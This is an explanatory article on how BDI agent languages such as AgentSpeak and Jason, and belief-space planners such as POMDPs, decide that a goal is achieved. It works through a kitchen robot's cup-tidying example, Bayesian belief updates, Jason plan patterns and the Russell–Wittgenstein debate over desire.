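# Goals judged by an agent's beliefs rather than by the state of the world: BDI languages and belief-space planning

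## Background: goals, beliefs and the two families of systems

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. An agent needs a way to determine when a task is finished. It can rarely observe this directly, so it usually compares the goal with its own stored information and stops when the two match. If that information is wrong, the agent may stop before the task is done or keep working after it is complete.

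Two families of systems make this test explicit enough to study. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) family, a programmer builds an agent from the facts it holds true, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Planners, the other family, compute a course of action from a model of the world, and some work with many possible worlds at once or with a probability for each. In both families, "belief" is a technical term for an entry in a store or a number attached to a possibility, and it does not imply consciousness.

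### The world and the agent's information about it

The example here is a household robot that has to put a cup in the cupboard and has only a camera for locating the cup. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use a goal of this kind in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, but for a more complex robot with wheels, an arm, a gripper and several sensors.

The world state is how things are, including where the cup is, whether or not the robot has any record of it. The robot's information about the cup is stored in its memory and can differ from the world state. The camera can miss a cup in plain view or mistake a bowl for a cup. The gripper can drop the cup while carrying it. Someone can take the cup out of the cupboard after the camera's last image.

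Better sensors reduce a robot's uncertainty, but Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez hold that a robot in a house cannot, in general, sense enough to remove all the uncertainty that matters. For example, it will not have a record of what every container holds or where someone left the car keys. It must therefore take some actions to gather information, such as opening a cupboard or asking a person.

### The belief-desire-intention design

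The BDI design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 gave an account of practical reasoning, or reasoning that ends in action. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan divide it into deciding which state of affairs to bring about and then deciding how. Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System applied the idea the same year, and AgentSpeak, a small logic-based language that Rao introduced in 1996, captures that system's main features. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described OASIS, a BDI system for managing air traffic that was then on trial at Sydney airport.

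A BDI agent has four main parts. The belief base stores what the agent currently holds to be true. Goals are, in the simplest case, conditions to bring about. The plan library contains recipes that the developer normally writes in advance. Intentions are the courses of action the agent has committed to.

*Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan as having three parts. The trigger is the kind of event the plan responds to. The context condition is what the agent must believe for the plan to be suitable. The body is a series of steps, which can be actions, tests, or smaller goals that call for plans of their own. An intention is in practice a stack of such plans, each one serving the plan beneath it.

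An interpreter runs the agent by repeating a short cycle. For the robot and the cup, one round goes like this:

1. *Sense.* The interpreter collects new events. The owner has sent the robot the goal of having the cup in the cupboard, and the camera has registered a cup on the table.
2. *Update.* The statement that the cup is on the table goes into the belief base.
3. *Select a plan.* The interpreter looks for plans whose trigger matches the new goal, and keeps those whose context condition follows from the belief base. One plan requires the cup to be on the table. It passes, and becomes an intention.
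4. *Act.* The robot carries out one step of the plan at the top of an intention, perhaps driving to the table. Then the cycle starts again.

The third step depends entirely on the belief base. If a child has meanwhile carried the cup off to the garden, the plan still passes the check. The effects of the action in the fourth step reach the belief base only through the sensors, in the next round at the earliest.

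According to de Silva and colleagues, most BDI languages store only positive statements about particular things in the agent's belief base, such as "the cup is on the table". Where such a language has negation, a statement counts as false if the agent can neither find it in the base nor derive it from what is there. A robot that has looked into an empty cupboard can therefore have the same belief base as one that has never opened it. Some languages, such as Jason, a widely used extension of AgentSpeak, also let the programmer store explicit negative statements, so that "the cup is not in the cupboard" differs from having no entry.

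Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define an agent's beliefs as "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information about itself, other agents and its environment. BDI software often makes little provision for such uncertainty. According to the survey *Planning in BDI agents*, virtually all interpreters of BDI languages assume a fully observable environment, in which the agent's percepts determine the current state. A statement is either in the belief base or absent from it, and can't be marked as probable. De Silva and colleagues list extensions that attach probabilities or degrees of certainty to beliefs. In one, by Coelho and Nogueira, the update uses probabilities internally but passes only the most probable percept to the belief base, which therefore doesn't record the uncertainty.

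*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) uses a version of AgentSpeak that labels every belief with its source: perception, a message from another agent, or the agent itself. The agent itself can be a source because a plan may include an instruction that adds a statement directly to the belief base, as a kind of mental note. So the agent may believe that the cup is in the cupboard because its camera registered the cup, because another robot reported it, or because a programmer ended the tidying plan with a line that adds this belief. In the last case, it may be that nobody has checked whether the cup is there. A plan's context condition can require a particular source, but if the programmer doesn't specify one, the condition accepts a belief from any source.

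### Planning, and where a planner tests the goal

Selecting a ready-made recipe takes little computation, but somebody has to write the recipe first. A planner composes one itself by searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where a goal condition holds. It needs descriptions of the initial state and of each available action, along with the goal condition.

The standard early example is STRIPS, the planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Looking back, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) summarised what is now called the classical planning problem, in which the world changes only when a single agent acts, and each action takes it from one static state to another. STRIPS represented the world as a collection of logical statements, for instance that a certain door connects two rooms. An action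 description, or operator, turned one such collection into another, and STRIPS searched for a series of operators that would make the goal statement true in the resulting collection.

In the cup example, the initial collection contains the statements that the cup is on the table and that the gripper is empty. The grasping operator replaces these with the statement that the cup is in the gripper. The placing operator then replaces that statement with one that the cup is in the cupboard. The goal statement is now true in the model, so the planner has succeeded, although the robot has not yet moved.

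A classical planner tests the goal on its model of the world. A plan that succeeds in the model will also succeed in the real world if the initial description is correct, the operators describe what the actions really do, and nobody interferes. Classical planning assumes these conditions hold, so it does not need to separate the state of the world from the agent's information about it.

Dropping the assumption that actions always work is comparatively easy. The robot can observe the result of each step and replan if the result is not what it expected. As Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point out, this kind of replanning handles uncertainty about what an action will do, but not uncertainty about the current state. If the robot cannot tell whether the cup is in the cupboard, it has no single initial state from which to replan.

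### Belief states

An environment is partially observable when an agent's observations do not determine which state the world is in. The planner then replaces its single model of the world with a belief state, a summary of what the world may be like. A belief state can be a set of possible worlds, such as one where the cup is on the table and one where it is in the cupboard. It can also be a probability distribution over those worlds, such as 0.8 for the cupboard and 0.2 for the table.

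An agent that keeps track of only the most likely world, and plans as if it were the real one, ignores its own uncertainty. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the example of a robot in an office building. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. The robot may do best to read a sign or ask for directions, but it would have no reason to do either if it recorded only the most likely floor.

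Their framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The reward function gives the reward for each action in each state, and a planner that cannot observe the state averages this reward over its belief state.

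The agent has two components. A state estimator computes the new belief state from the old one, the last action and the last observation. A policy then picks the next action from the belief state alone. If the estimator computes correctly, the belief state contains everything in the history of actions and observations that bears on the present state, so the policy does not need the history itself.

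The computation is Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old probability of state s and b′(s′) the new probability of state s′, then

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum covers every way the action could have led to s′, each weighted by the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

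Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent can try to move EAST or WEST. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent one cell in the opposite direction. If a wall at either end blocks the movement, the agent stays where it is. Cells 1, 2 and 4 look identical, while the goal cell looks different. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells. It tries to move EAST twice and does not see the goal either time.

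| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First EAST, before the observation | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| No goal in view | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second EAST, before the observation | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| No goal in view | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The second row comes from the sum. To be in cell 2 after the first move, the agent must have started in cell 1 and moved successfully, which gives 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.300. To be in cell 1, it must have failed from cell 1, against the wall, or from cell 2, which gives 2 × 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.067. The agent then observes that it does not see the goal, which it would certainly have seen from cell 3, so that entry drops to zero. The other three entries add up to 0.667, and dividing each by this total gives the third row. The same procedure applies to the second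 move.

The agent saw the same blank cell both times, but its belief state is now much more informative. By far the most likely reason it hasn't seen the goal after trying to go EAST twice is that it was in cell 4 all along, pushing against the wall. Trying to go WEST would now reach the goal with probability 0.68, and trying EAST again would reach it with probability 0.22. A planner that tracked only the set of possible cells would learn nothing from these moves, because cells 1, 2 and 4 all remain possible after each one.

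In the corridor, the agent sees the goal whenever it is in the goal cell and never anywhere else, so a belief that it has arrived is always correct. The kitchen robot's camera can be wrong. In a small example by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, an object may be in any of three places, and an attempt to move it fails with probability 0.2 and leaves it where it was. With probability 0.2 the robot overlooks an object that is present, and with probability 0.1 it reports one that is absent. Suppose the same rates apply to the kitchen robot, which starts out certain, and correct, that the cup is on the table. After it tries to put the cup in the cupboard, the probability that the cup is there is 0.8. It then looks into the cupboard. If the camera registers no cup, the probability falls to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.18), or about 0.47. If the camera registers a cup, it rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.02), or about 0.97.

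Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez write the robot's goal as a condition on these numbers: "With probability greater than 0.95, the cup is in the cupboard." One sighting meets this condition. After the same image, a BDI agent that trusts its camera would store the statement that the cup is in the cupboard. Both robots would then stop, and in about three of every hundred such cases the cup would still be on the table.

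## What a goal is about, when it ends, and how plans are compared

In those three cases in a hundred, the robot has passed its own test and the owner still has a cup on the table. Whether the goal has succeeded depends on which job the words "the cup is in the cupboard" are doing. They can do any of these:

- As a *satisfaction condition*, they state what must be true in the world for the owner to have what she asked for. Only the location of the cup matters here, whatever the robot has recorded.
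- As a *stopping test*, they are a check that the program runs. When the check passes, the robot drops the goal as achieved.
- As a *choice criterion*, they supply the quantity by which the robot compares plans before it acts, such as the probability that each plan ends with the cup in the cupboard.

A single formula often has more than one role, and the change is easy to miss. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) describes a declarative goal as a state of the world that the agent seeks. This satisfaction condition is written Env ⊨ s, meaning that s holds in the environment. The paper then proposes a programming construct, Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". Here s and f are formulae about the agent's beliefs, so s has become a stopping test.

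If s or f already holds, the interpreter does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from P and aborts it as soon as either condition becomes true. If the plan finishes and both conditions are still false, the interpreter tries again. Completing a plan is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat on its way to food on a table. The cat happens to find food on a shelf, abandons the rest of its route and eats there. In another version someone moves the food, and the cat reaches the table as planned but still has its goal. Whether s refers to the world or to the agent's beliefs matters only when the agent is mistaken or uninformed, and in both versions the cat notices where the food is.

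### The four cases

The cup either is or is not in the cupboard, and the robot either believes that it is there or does not. The last column of the table gives the probability of each combination after the robot has tried once to put the cup away and looked once, using the error rates from the kitchen example. The robot counts as believing this when its camera has registered the cup.

| Where the cup is | Does the robot believe it is in the cupboard? | What the robot does | Probability |
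|---|---|---|---|
| In the cupboard | Yes | Stops, correctly | 0.64 |
| In the cupboard | No | Continues and wastes effort | 0.16 |
| Elsewhere | Yes | Stops wrongly | 0.02 |
| Elsewhere | No | Continues, correctly | 0.18 |

A robot that wrongly stops pursuing a goal is likely to stay in error longer than one that wrongly continues. If it keeps looking for a cup it has already put away, it keeps collecting images, and one of these will probably show the cup. Once it has dropped the goal, it has no reason to look again. Unless another task takes it back to the cupboard, the false entry may stay in its memory until the owner complains.

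### Russell, Wittgenstein and the punch

An agent's goal could be defined more simply, without a satisfaction condition, as whatever makes the agent stop. Bertrand Russell defended a theory of this form for animals and people in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). His basic unit is the "behaviour-cycle", a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, which is normally followed by a period of rest. The animal "desires" that purpose while the cycle lasts.

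A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about, goes to food, eats and lies down. Russell thought we need not suppose that the animal has food in mind throughout, because discomfort pushes it from one movement to the next. A bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the young it will raise there. People form beliefs about what they want, but Russell held that these beliefs can be wrong, since only experience shows what will end a discomfort.

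Ludwig Wittgenstein objects in *Philosophical Remarks* that if I wanted an apple, and someone punched me in the stomach so that I lost my appetite, then on this theory "the punch was the thing I originally wanted." Nicholas Griffin (2015) quotes this objection in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. He notes that Wittgenstein names no target, but has little doubt that the target was Russell.

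Griffin also points out that Russell had used much the same argument in 1913, against William James's theory of knowledge. In Russell's example, a man sets out for the next street, hoping to find his dog there, and falls into a coal cellar that the dog has also fallen into. He has found the dog, but nobody would say that he knew where it was. In Griffin's version, the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's later definition the man wanted to fall into a cellar.

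Russell's definition does make an exception for accidents, and a defender could count the punch as one. Peter Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, replies that this is circular, because what counts as an accident depends on what counts as the behaviour-cycle it interrupts. He thinks a better repair is to require that the ending bring pleasure or relief, and that the agent's own behaviour, set off by the discomfort, have caused it. This excludes the punch, and also the case in which somebody secretly puts a mood-lifting drug in my coffee. Baumann concedes that the case is different if I deliberately pull unhappy faces until my companion drugs the coffee, because then my own behaviour has produced the relief.

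Even the repaired theory gives the wrong object for some desires. Baumann quotes an example from Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*: "I wished for an apple but a pear has satisfied me". The remark makes sense in ordinary speech, but it would not make sense if the object of a wish were by definition whatever satisfies it. Baumann therefore distinguishes between a desire merely ceasing, as after the punch, being satisfied, as with the pear, and being fulfilled, which requires an apple.

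Griffin considers a statistical version of Russell's theory, in which the purpose is the result that *tends* to end the cycle. A search for apples seldom ends with a punch, so the punch would not count as its purpose. But an observer counting how such searches end must first decide which behaviour is a search for apples, which requires already knowing what the person wants.

Wittgenstein held that a wish for an apple specifies its object whether or not an apple ever arrives. The relation is "internal" because a wish with a different object would be a different wish. P. M. S. Hacker, in *Intentionality and the Harmony between Thought and Reality*, explains that the thought that it is raining would not be that thought if rain did not make it true. He adds that what a person thinks is the same whether the thought is true or false. The robot's entry "the cup is in the cupboard" likewise has the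 same content whether the robot stops correctly or wrongly, so the robot cannot tell from the entry whether it stopped correctly.

The kitchen robot is a good test of this dispute because its mechanism is known. If an observer watches it stop after one sighting on a hundred occasions, the cup will be in the cupboard on about 97 of them, but the robot will have recorded the cup as being there on all hundred. By Russell's definition, the purpose of the robot's behaviour is therefore the record. The statistical version gives the same answer, since the record is the more regular ending. This is accurate about what stops the robot but plainly wrong about what the owner asked for, and on that point Wittgenstein's objection succeeds. The robot's case is easier than a person's because the owner's instruction supplies the satisfaction condition. Baumann remarks that Wittgenstein gave no alternative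 account of where the content of a human desire comes from.

Part of Russell's view survives. Baumann observes that "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" sounds paradoxical. He concludes that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would satisfy her, at least to some degree. Her belief links fulfilment to satisfaction, and experience can prove it wrong. Similarly, a robot's designer chooses a stopping test because she expects it to pass when the cup is in the cupboard and fail otherwise, and she may be mistaken.

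Russell saw that a belief can take the place of the fact. People want universal admiration, for example, and can get a good part of the satisfaction by "the much easier operation of believing" that they have it. He called this a "desire for beliefs, as opposed to desire for the actual facts", and traced self-deception to it. He added that such a belief never removes the original discomfort completely. A robot with a simple stopping test has no such remaining discomfort, so once the belief is in its memory, the test passes and the robot stops.

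### Why an agent can test only its own information

No robot can decide when to stop by the state of the cupboard itself instead of its record of the cupboard, because whatever it does next, including stopping, depends only on the contents of its memory and the signals now reaching it. Suppose these are identical on two evenings, but on the first the cup is behind the closed cupboard door, and on the second a child has taken it out unseen. The robot will stop on both evenings or on neither, or, if its program involves chance, it will stop with the same probability on both. So any test that gives a definite answer about whether the cup is in the cupboard will be wrong on one of the two evenings.

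Let i(w) be the robot's information in world state w. If i(w₁) = i(w₂), then test(i(w₁)) = test(i(w₂)), even if the cup is in the cupboard in w₁ and not in w₂. Extra sensors reduce the number of such pairs, but the same argument applies to any that remain. For example, a pressure switch on the shelf shows only whether the switch is closed, and a jam jar will close it just as the cup does.

Shakil Khan's 2007 survey, *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, describes an account of ability that goes back to Robert Moore. On this account, to be able to carry out a complex action, an agent must know how to do each step when it comes, and know that it will eventually finish and will recognise when it has. The theories of commitment that Khan reviews also let an agent drop a goal when it *believes* it has achieved that goal.

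This conclusion doesn't imply that the agent will ever be wrong. In the four-cell corridor, the current observation always determines whether the agent has arrived. The argument also applies to agents without a belief base, since a machine that stops on a raw camera signal and stores nothing is still testing its own information. The test must use something inside the agent, but the designer can choose what it uses.

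### What the argument leaves open

One choice is what counts as evidence that the goal has been met. The robot could stop as soon as it has opened its gripper above the shelf, relying on the usual effect of that action, or it could look again before stopping. In most of the logics that Khan surveys, an agent that tests whether a statement is true rules out every possible world where the answer differs from the answer in the real world, so the test can't mislead it the way a kitchen camera can.

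The designer must also decide which components may write the belief. CAN, the plan language that Winikoff and colleagues build around their goal construct, allows mental notes like those in AgentSpeak. Under CAN's rules, a plan for Goal(s, P, f) can consist of a single line that adds s to the belief base. After the interpreter runs that line, s follows from the agent's beliefs, so the goal ends as a success. A designer could prevent this by accepting s only from the camera, and the robot's stopping test would still be based on its beliefs.

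The threshold sets how sure the robot must be before it stops. With a threshold of 0.75, the kitchen robot would stop right after putting the cup away and would be wrong 20 times in a hundred, compared with about 3 at its present threshold of 0.95. With 0.99 it needs a second sighting, which raises the probability to 0.996 if the errors in the two images are independent. They may well not be, since a smudge on the lens that causes one error will probably cause another. The stricter threshold also means that a robot that has put the cup away and seen it there must look once more, and only the owner can decide how many extra looks are justified to avoid a misplaced cup.

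The remaining choice is how the robot compares plans before it acts. It can rank them by the world states it predicts or by the beliefs it predicts it will have. For example, the robot could put the cup away, or put it away and then look, and do nothing further in either case. The cup ends up in the cupboard with probability 0.8 under both plans, so the predicted world states are equally good. Looking only adds time, so a robot that ranks by world states picks the shorter plan. It has a reason to look only if the image could change what it does next, for instance by sparing it an unnecessary second attempt.

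Suppose the robot now ranks the plans by the probability that it will end up more than 0.95 sure. If it doesn't look, it stays 0.8 sure, so that plan never succeeds. If it looks, the camera registers the cup with probability 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.66, so the longer plan ranks higher. Ranking by predicted beliefs gives the robot a reason to gather information, though in some designs it also favours a plan that changes the record without moving the cup. The unavoidability argument has no bearing on the choice of how to rank plans, because a robot can choose a plan by predicting where the cup will be and still rely on its own information to decide when to stop.

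### Judges outside the agent

Somebody else can judge the robot's success without relying on the robot's information. If researchers run the robot in a simulated kitchen, their scoring program can read the cup's position from the simulation's variables. The program can therefore distinguish all four cases in the table, whereas the robot can only distinguish believing from not believing. The score can still be wrong if the researchers write the condition badly, so that a cup on top of the cupboard counts as being in it.

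A real kitchen has no such variable, so a person has to open the door and look. She too can act only on her own information and may mistake a similar cup for the right one. Her advantage is that her errors are largely independent of the robot's, since a smudge on its lens does not affect her eyes. She loses this advantage if she judges by the robot's camera image or by its report that the task is done. If she tells the robot her verdict so that it knows when to stop, the robot must again decide whether to trust the message.

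## Achievement goals in AgentSpeak and related languages

The original version of AgentSpeak, a widely cited BDI language, drops an achievement goal without checking it against the agent's belief base. Rao published this version in 1996 as AgentSpeak(L). A programmer writes an achievement goal as !g, where g is a statement, such as `in_cupboard(cup)`, that describes a state of the world to bring about. The interpreter uses the goal only to find a plan. It looks for a plan with the trigger +!g, which stands for the arrival of the goal g, runs the plan's body, and treats the goal as achieved once the body has ended.

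The kitchen robot might have this plan:

```
+!in_cupboard(cup) : on_table(cup)
   <- go(table); grasp(cup); go(cupboard); place(cup).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context condition between the colon and the arrow, and the body, here four actions, after the arrow. Suppose the cup slips out of the gripper halfway to the cupboard. The robot drives on and opens its empty gripper above the shelf. That completes the body, so the goal succeeds. It succeeds even if the camera has detected the cup on the floor and the robot correctly believes that the cup is not in the cupboard. If the goal was a step in a plan for tidying the kitchen, that plan now continues with its next step, such as closing the cupboard door.

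The interpreter gets some feedback from the robot's body. *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (Bordini and Hübner, 2010) gives formal rules in which every action returns true or false. A plan fails if one of its actions returns false, for instance because something blocks the robot's way. It also fails if one of its tests fails, or if the agent has no applicable plan for one of its subgoals. However, if an arm makes its placing movement with nothing in the gripper, the action may well return true, because the arm did carry out the movement.

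In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues distinguish "goals-to-do" from "goals-to-be". A goal-to-do, or procedural goal, is a course of action to carry out, and a goal-to-be is what other researchers call a declarative goal. They observe that early agent languages gave goals various names, such as "commitments" in Agent-0 and "intentions" in AgentSpeak, but built all of them from actions. Theorists' logics for agents treated goals as states of affairs, so nobody could apply them directly to programs in these languages.

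A programmer may still want a procedural goal. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (2006), give the example of a museum robot with the goal `!patrol`. No plan or percept ever adds the belief `patrol`, so a robot that had to believe it before stopping would patrol for ever. Their program instead ends the goal at dawn, when the robot no longer believes that it is night. They therefore think it important that the interpreter does not treat every goal as declarative, and they let the programmer add a test where one is needed.

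### Adding the test

AgentSpeak already has a test goal, `?g`, which succeeds if g matches something in the agent's belief base. Hübner and colleagues turn a procedural goal into a declarative one by putting this test at the end of every plan for g. If the robot has dropped the cup and its camera detects nothing in the cupboard, `?in_cupboard(cup)` fails, and so does the plan.

In Jason, an extension of AgentSpeak, when a test goal ?g fails, the interpreter looks for a plan with the trigger +?g before it fails the current plan. The new plan can look for the answer, for example by opening the cupboard and looking inside. Bordini and Hübner remark that this makes the difference between a test goal and an achievement goal "rather subtle". If the new plan runs to its end, Jason treats the test as passed without consulting the belief base again. A programmer who writes a plan for looking into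 the cupboard must therefore make it fail when the cup is not there, or the robot will pass its closing test just by looking.

A closing test alone also leaves the robot slow to notice good luck. It would run the whole plan even if the cup was in the cupboard from the start, and it would carry on if the owner put the cup away in the meantime. The full pattern, which Hübner and colleagues call DG for "declarative goal", adds a plan for each of these cases:

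```
+!in_cupboard(cup) : in_cupboard(cup) <- true.

+!in_cupboard(cup) : on_table(cup)
   <- go(table); grasp(cup); go(cupboard); place(cup);
      ?in_cupboard(cup).

+in_cupboard(cup) : true
   <- .dropGoal(in_cupboard(cup), true).
```

If the robot already believes that the cup is in the cupboard, the first plan applies and does nothing. The second is the original plan with its closing test. A new belief triggers the third, so its trigger has no exclamation mark. Its body is an internal action, which changes the agent's own data without moving the robot. Later versions of Jason call this action `.succeed_goal`. A preprocessor can generate the extra lines from the procedural plans.

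To see what `.dropGoal` does, recall that an intention is a stack of plans. The plan for tidying the kitchen might be at the bottom, the plan for the cup above it, and a plan for some smaller step, such as freeing a stuck drawer, on top. The instruction removes the upper two, and the tidying plan resumes just after the point where it asked for the goal. In Bordini and Hübner's formal rule, the intention

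j′ [te : ct ← !G; h] j″

becomes

j′ [te : ct ← h]

Here G is the goal, and the brackets contain the plan that set it, with trigger te, context ct and remaining steps h. The symbol j′ stands for the plans below that plan, and j″ for everything the agent had stacked above it to achieve G. The rule applies to every intention that contains the goal, including those waiting for an action to finish, so a single new belief can end several tasks at once.

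Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge write in *Plan Patterns for Declarative Goals in AgentSpeak* that, with these additions, the agent counts g as achieved when it believes g.

### One run with a true percept and one with a false one

The following trace assumes that each action finishes before the next cycle begins. Williams describes the order of work within a cycle in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Lecture 21*. Jason first compares the current percepts with the belief base. By default, it adds new percepts, deletes those no longer present, and creates an event for each change. It then reads its messages, chooses a plan for one event, and carries out one step of one intention. Jason queues both events and intentions.

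In the first run, the robot puts the cup away and the camera registers it there. In the second run, the cupboard door is open and the camera briefly registers a bowl on the shelf as the cup. A is the intention to put the cup away, and B is the intention that contains `.dropGoal`.

| Cycle | Run with a true percept | Run with a false percept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's request arrives. The second plan applies and becomes A. The robot drives to the table. | The same. |
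| 2 | The beliefs do not change. A continues: the robot grasps the cup. | The camera registers the bowl as the cup. `in_cupboard(cup)` enters the belief base, and its event creates B. A has been waiting longer, so it goes first: the robot grasps the cup. |
| 3 | `on_table(cup)` leaves the belief base. The robot drives to the cupboard. | The new image is correct, so `on_table(cup)` and `in_cupboard(cup)` both leave the belief base. B takes its turn, and `.dropGoal` removes A. |
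| 4 | The robot places the cup. | The robot stands at the table, holding the cup. |
| 5 | The camera registers the cup. `in_cupboard(cup)` enters the belief base, and its event creates B. A goes first: the closing test passes and the goal ends. | No change. |
| 6 | B takes its turn, and `.dropGoal` finds no goal to end. | No change. |

In cycle 2 of the second run, the belief base contains the beliefs that the cup is on the table and that it is in the cupboard. Jason's default update adds each percept separately without checking whether they are compatible. A programmer could add a check, but it would also have to determine which belief to reject.

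When the robot drops the goal in cycle 3, it no longer believes that the cup is in the cupboard, but the event that the belief created has already started B. Making `in_cupboard(cup)` the context condition of the third plan would not help, because the interpreter checks the context in cycle 2, when the robot still holds the belief. Testing for the belief again in the plan's body, just before `.dropGoal`, would catch this particular error. Hübner and colleagues mention that some of their patterns need atomic execution, in which no other intention runs until the plan has finished, and that they leave this out of the printed code for clarity. If B ran atomically, the robot would drop the goal in cycle 2 while it still held the belief, but the cup would still be on the table.

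The plan that lets the robot benefit from an early success also exposes it to every camera error during the task. In the kitchen example, the camera registers an absent object with probability 0.1. If it takes n images of the cupboard while the robot is still fetching the cup, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false sighting is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.19 for two images, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten, so each check has to be more reliable if the robot checks more often. By comparison, a robot that looks only once, after placing the cup, stops wrongly in about 2 tasks out of a hundred.

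The closing test `?in_cupboard(cup)` can also fail when the robot has placed the cup correctly but the camera misses it. Under the DG pattern the robot then abandons the goal, because Jason discards an intention when one of its plans fails and the programmer has written no plan for that failure. At the kitchen robot's error rates, it abandons the goal in 16 out of 100 tasks with the cup where the owner wanted it, and in another 18 with the cup elsewhere. A slow camera has the same effect. The test comes one step after the placing action, so if processing an image takes two cycles, the belief arrives too late.

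To make the robot try again, the programmer can add a plan for the failure event, which Jason writes as -!g:

```
-!in_cupboard(cup) : true <- !in_cupboard(cup).
```

If the robot has acquired the belief in the meantime, the first plan applies and the goal ends correctly. If it hasn't, the robot may have no applicable plan, since the cup is no longer on the table. Hübner and colleagues describe further patterns for different commitment strategies, which determine how long the agent keeps pursuing the goal in such a case.

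### Where the belief comes from

The DG pattern does not require the belief to come from the camera, so a percept, a mental note or a message from another agent can end the goal. According to Jason's documentation, the interpreter records a belief's source in an annotation, a label in square brackets after the belief: `in_cupboard(cup)[source(percept)]` for perception, `[source(self)]` for a mental note, and `[source(robot2)]` for a message from an agent called robot2.

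The pattern accepts all three because Jason matches an event to a plan's trigger if the event has at least the annotations that the trigger lists. A trigger with no annotations therefore matches an event from any source, and the test `?in_cupboard(cup)` likewise accepts the belief whatever its label.

A percept ended the goal in both runs above, but a mental note or a message can also end it. Suppose the programmer finds the camera too unreliable and adds `+in_cupboard(cup)` after `place(cup)`, since placing a cup normally puts it in the cupboard. This mental note makes the plan's closing test pass even if the robot dropped the cup. Similarly, if robot2 mistakes the bowl for the cup and sends a message that the cup is in the cupboard, the first robot stops wherever it is, even if its own camera shows the cup in its gripper.

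How long a belief lasts also depends on its source. Jason deletes a percept once it is no longer among the current percepts, but a mental note or a reported belief stays until an instruction or message removes it. In the false run above, the robot lost the false belief one cycle later. If the owner repeats her request, the robot will not report success, although it still needs a plan for a cup that is already in its gripper. If the false belief were a mental note, it would still be there when the owner complained and repeated the request, so the first plan of the DG pattern would apply and the robot would report success without moving.

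Even the disappearance of a percept can end a goal. In Hübner and colleagues' museum program, the robot has a goal `clean(X,Y)` for each place where it perceives waste, and the pattern they apply generates this plan:

```
-waste(X,Y) : true <- .dropGoal(clean(X,Y), true).
```

Ending the goal when the waste percept disappears is meant for cases where the waste is no longer there, so the robot has no reason to continue. But the robot's cleaning plan is `pick; go(bin); drop`. If the percept disappears as soon as the robot picks up the waste, the goal ends at that point as a success, and the robot never carries the waste to the bin. The goal would also end if the percept disappeared only because the waste passed out of the camera's view.

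A programmer who wants only the camera to count can write the source into the pattern:

```
+!in_cupboard(cup) : in_cupboard(cup)[source(percept)] <- true.

+!in_cupboard(cup) : on_table(cup)
   <- go(table); grasp(cup); go(cupboard); place(cup);
      ?in_cupboard(cup)[source(percept)].

+in_cupboard(cup)[source(percept)] : true
   <- .dropGoal(in_cupboard(cup), true).
```

The label has to appear in all three places. If the programmer adds it to the closing test but forgets the trigger of the last plan, a message from robot2 can still end the goal early. Even with all three labels, the agent accepts the bowl, because a false percept has the same label as a true one.

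The restriction can also exclude good evidence. The museum robot in Hübner and colleagues' program has a sensor that reports its battery level as a number. One plan deletes the belief `battery_charged` when the level is below 20 per cent, and another adds it when the battery is full. Because a plan adds this belief, Jason labels it as the agent's own note, even though it rests directly on a sensor reading. A test that accepted only percepts would never register a full battery. A test that also accepted notes could admit bad evidence, because a note that a plan derives from a false message has the same label as one derived from a sensor reading. The label identifies only the last step by which a belief reached the belief base, not the evidence behind that step.

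The label does not always come from the interpreter, either. Hübner and colleagues have a pattern for maintenance goals, which require the agent to keep a condition true. Its program begins by asserting the condition, and the agent assumes it holds until the first percepts arrive. In the version in Williams's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Lecture 24*, this opening line is `g[source(percept)]`. The line is an initial belief that the programmer wrote with the percept label attached, although Williams explains it as a value from a sensor.

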